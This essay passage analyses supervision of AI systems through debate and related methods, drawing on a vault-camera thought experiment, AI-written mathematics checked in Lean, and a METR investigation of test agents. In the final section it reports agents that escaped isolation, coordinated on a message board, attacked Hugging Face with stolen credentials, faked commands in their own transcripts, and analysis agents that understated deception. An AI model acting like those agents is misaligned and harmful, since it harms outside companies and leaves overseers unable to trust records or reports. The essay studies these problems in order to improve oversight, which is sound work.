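Knowing one's own plan gives a similar advantage. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws. Someone planning a theft thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who sees the video and the full list of actions thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. Three flaws picked at random would include number 9 only 3% of the time, but an observer told to look at number 9 could follow the whole plan.

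It isn't obvious whether this is an information gap or a capability gap. The observer has the same video and list of actions as the system, so a skilled enough observer could work out what happened. If the test is whether the judge has the same starting material, this is a capability gap. In practice, though, the observer is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story, because one fact would tell them what happened. The important difference is that nobody can verify that fact the way a program checks a debater's quotation against a story, because there is no text of what the system knows.

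Christiano and colleagues consider installing more cameras a sensible response, but think it might fail against sophisticated enough plans. They also dislike depending on it, since people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Debate is another possible remedy, because AI assistants could teach people what the system has learned. Christiano and colleagues see a problem even if such assistants work and are honest, because training a network to make predictions may take far fewer resources than finding an explanation that people can understand. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far fewer resources to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. In the extreme case, the most accurate model of the vault might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".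 *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

In that extreme case, supervisors have every parameter of the system but can't interpret them, which is a capability gap by any definition. Christiano and colleagues look for solutions that hold in the worst case, and say that some of the problems they study may never arise. Their argument therefore shows that a system could withhold a simple fact from its supervisors, but not how often this will happen.

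Hidden-story debates are the closest experimental model, particularly the condition in which Khan and colleagues let the debaters argue but not quote. Even that condition is easier than supervising an AI whose knowledge exists only in its parameters, because the experimenter can check the story to see who was right, and both debaters have read the same plain English. A closer model would give the debaters facts stored only in a network's parameters and test whether a judge can extract them.

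### A shortage of time

A different view is that people could eventually judge most of what an AI system does. They would only need to know whether the action it took was good enough, not what the best possible action was. But systems will take far too many actions for anyone to examine each one thoroughly, so the purpose of debate and similar methods is to get more accuracy from each hour of human attention.

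A hypothetical company's AI systems submit 10,000 changes to its software every day, 100 of them harmful. Its reviewers have a total of 500 hours a day. A full review takes two hours and always finds the harm, so they can review 250 changes and expect to catch two or three harmful ones. If reading a debate about a change takes 12 minutes and lets a reviewer catch 90% of harmful changes, they can review 2,500 changes and expect to catch about 22 harmful ones. The company then catches nine times as many harmful changes, even though each review is less accurate. Debate would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy per question.

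Delay matters as well as total hours. Slow reviews hold up the work of a system that has to wait for approval before it acts, and late verdicts make training less effective if developers train on them.

This view depends on how capable the dangerous systems are. If the first systems that can transform society are only somewhat smarter than people, few of their actions would escape a review that used the project's whole budget. As actions become subtler, the cost of reviewing each one grows until it exceeds any possible budget, and an unaffordable review is then no different from an impossible one. "Enough time" can also include years of learning a new field, in which case the supervisor lacks skill and not only time. Dividing an argument into small steps saves time, but this helps little if nobody can find the faulty step.

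The timed reading test that Bowman and colleagues used is a simple model of this shortage. Debates about hidden stories are another, if we think of the judge as someone who could read the story but doesn't have time. A debate in the format of Khan and colleagues is 900 words long, less than a fifth of the length of a 5,000-word story, and such debates closed about three fifths of the model judge's gap. Reading the debate instead of the story could therefore be worthwhile for a busy supervisor.

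But a judge in those debates can't open the story to check a disputed passage, the way a busy supervisor could. A better experiment would give the judge the whole text, penalize every minute used, and compare debate with unaided reading for the same total time. Michael and colleagues took a step in that direction by penalizing judges for each extra round, but the judges couldn't spend their time reading the story.

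### Mathematics that anyone can download

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), on ten other research problems, had already acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

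Readers of a manuscript have the entire proof, so if they can't follow it, they may lack the capability, but the proof may also be badly written. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, which suggests a capability gap. But another mathematician complained that some of the writing was AI slop, so a clearer explanation might have helped. If an expert fails to follow a badly written proof in a few days, we can't tell whether the expert lacks the skill to follow it at all.

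The corrections suggest that people can check at least part of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A wrong sign may be hard to find in a long proof, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

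Time is clearly short. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript (an invented and probably optimistic figure), checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Sharing the work would help only partly, because few people can review a proof in any particular branch of mathematics. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said that publication only started the process, because people still needed time to understand the results.

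Readers also lack some facts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company didn't publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to release the problems the model failed to solve. A reader wouldn't need any of this to check a particular proof, but one deciding how far to trust an unchecked proof would like to know how often the model writes a convincing proof that is wrong.

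A later announcement created a much larger information gap. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Mathematicians outside the committee are now like a judge who can't see the story and has no debaters to quote from it. Publishing the proof would close the information gap immediately, but they would then be short of the skill and time needed to check it, as they are with the other manuscripts.

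### Proof checkers and verified quotations

OpenAI also released formal versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A user writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. A reader must also check that the file adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

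A reader who can't follow a proof can rely on Lean's check of it, just as a judge who hasn't read a story can rely on a quotation that the quotation program has verified. Neither has to be able to produce the evidence. Zhang and colleagues include proof assistants such as Lean among the exact outside checkers that a human reviewer could use, and note that a check can be easy for a computer but hard for a person.

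A proof accepted by Lean is stronger evidence than a verified quotation. The judge still has to decide what a quotation shows, but once Lean has accepted a proof, even a supervisor without mathematical skill can tell that the theorem follows from the axioms, without weighing arguments about it.

People still have to check whether the theorem in the file is the one they meant. For example, a file might state the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define a prime as any odd number. The theorem would then be trivial, because any even number *n* is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and *n* − 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and someone who saw only the theorem's name would think the model had settled a famous problem. Any mathematician could recognise the mistake, but only by reading the line that defines a prime.

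At this stage the supervisor's job resembles a hidden-story debate. The file may be enormous, but a debater who finds the faulty definition can quote it, and the judge can compare it with the usual one. The comparison is harder in advanced mathematics, where understanding a definition can take years of study, but it should still generally be much easier than following the proof.

Lean's acceptance of a formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The chatbot produced a Lean proof using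 the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it, so Lean had checked a different argument from the written one.

The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI had announced this proof in September and formalised it in Lean. In one place, the written paper bounds a function's derivatives (its rates of change) using four further derivatives of another function, while the Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about this part of the paper, it found the discrepancy and pointed to the relevant lines in a little over three minutes. People could then confirm the discrepancy by comparing the two results, so this is a small real case of a model acting as a useful critic.

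Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This mismatch does no harm if we only want to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more if developers use the Lean check to reward a model for its written reasoning, because the false proof in the simple example would have received full reward.

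Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical writing faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. So a supervisor can't rely on a program to do this check correctly for every text. The theorem leaves open whether people, or people with AI help, can check the particular translations they care about.

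A more immediate limit is coverage, since about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* also points out that Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, there is often nothing like Lean. No program can certify that a research plan is wise, for example, so supervisors would still have to weigh the arguments for it.

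Mathematics is convenient for testing capability gaps, but supervisors may soon need debate least in this subject, because the proof checker Lean can do so much of the checking. Experiments with debates about mathematics without a proof checker may be a better model for subjects that have no such tool.

### Seventy thousand messages

The records of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, posed a different problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what three outside researchers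 could establish in six days at OpenAI.

The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, the transcripts would total roughly a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of their own.

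The analysis agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR judged that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This is good evidence that time is the main shortage, because people who could have done the work well were available but didn't have enough time. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including how the agents' training had led to such behaviour, could take weeks or months.

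The investigators sometimes struggled to interpret what they read, mostly because they lacked context. For example, they first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and the messages then made sense. We learn little about this kind of mistake from experiments that test whether a weak judge can follow difficult reasoning.

The investigators were also missing facts. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked commands, so the record showed one command when the agent had run another. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no successful attempt to delete or rewrite the records afterwards, but couldn't rule one out.

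In the story experiments, a verified quotation is trustworthy because no debater can edit the story. When agents can alter the transcript, a program that finds a quotation in it confirms only that the words are there. Supervisors of such agents need records that the agents can't change. Without those records, the experiments with verified quotations are too optimistic a guide to how well supervision will work.

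The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which helped METR investigate their motives. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Without this reasoning, investigators would have had to infer the motives from the actions, as the observer of the vault has to. Even with it, they may have missed some motives. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer.

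The lack of time also made METR rely on analysis agents, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the summary, replied that it might have overstated the problem. Both agents erred in the attackers' favour. A debate in which one agent had to argue that the behaviour was deceptive might have exposed these errors, but somebody would still have had to read the original record to decide who was right.

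An experiment modelled on this case would give the judge a huge record with some forged entries, a fixed number of hours, and assistants that might be lying. Hidden-text debates are a better starting point than mathematics problems, because people could understand most of the facts in this case once somebody had found them. But the judge should be able to search the record, and the debaters should be able to tamper with part of it.

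We can't learn much from either case about the distant future that Kenton and colleagues have in mind, because people could still follow most of what these systems did. Supervisors could check for a capability gap by giving several experts unlimited time with a few randomly chosen manuscripts or transcripts. If the experts came to agree, the problem had probably been a lack of time or facts, though they could still agree on a mistake, since there would be no answer key. But if they still disagreed after months with all the material, or admitted that they couldn't follow it, the supervisors would have good reason to think that they now faced a capability gap.
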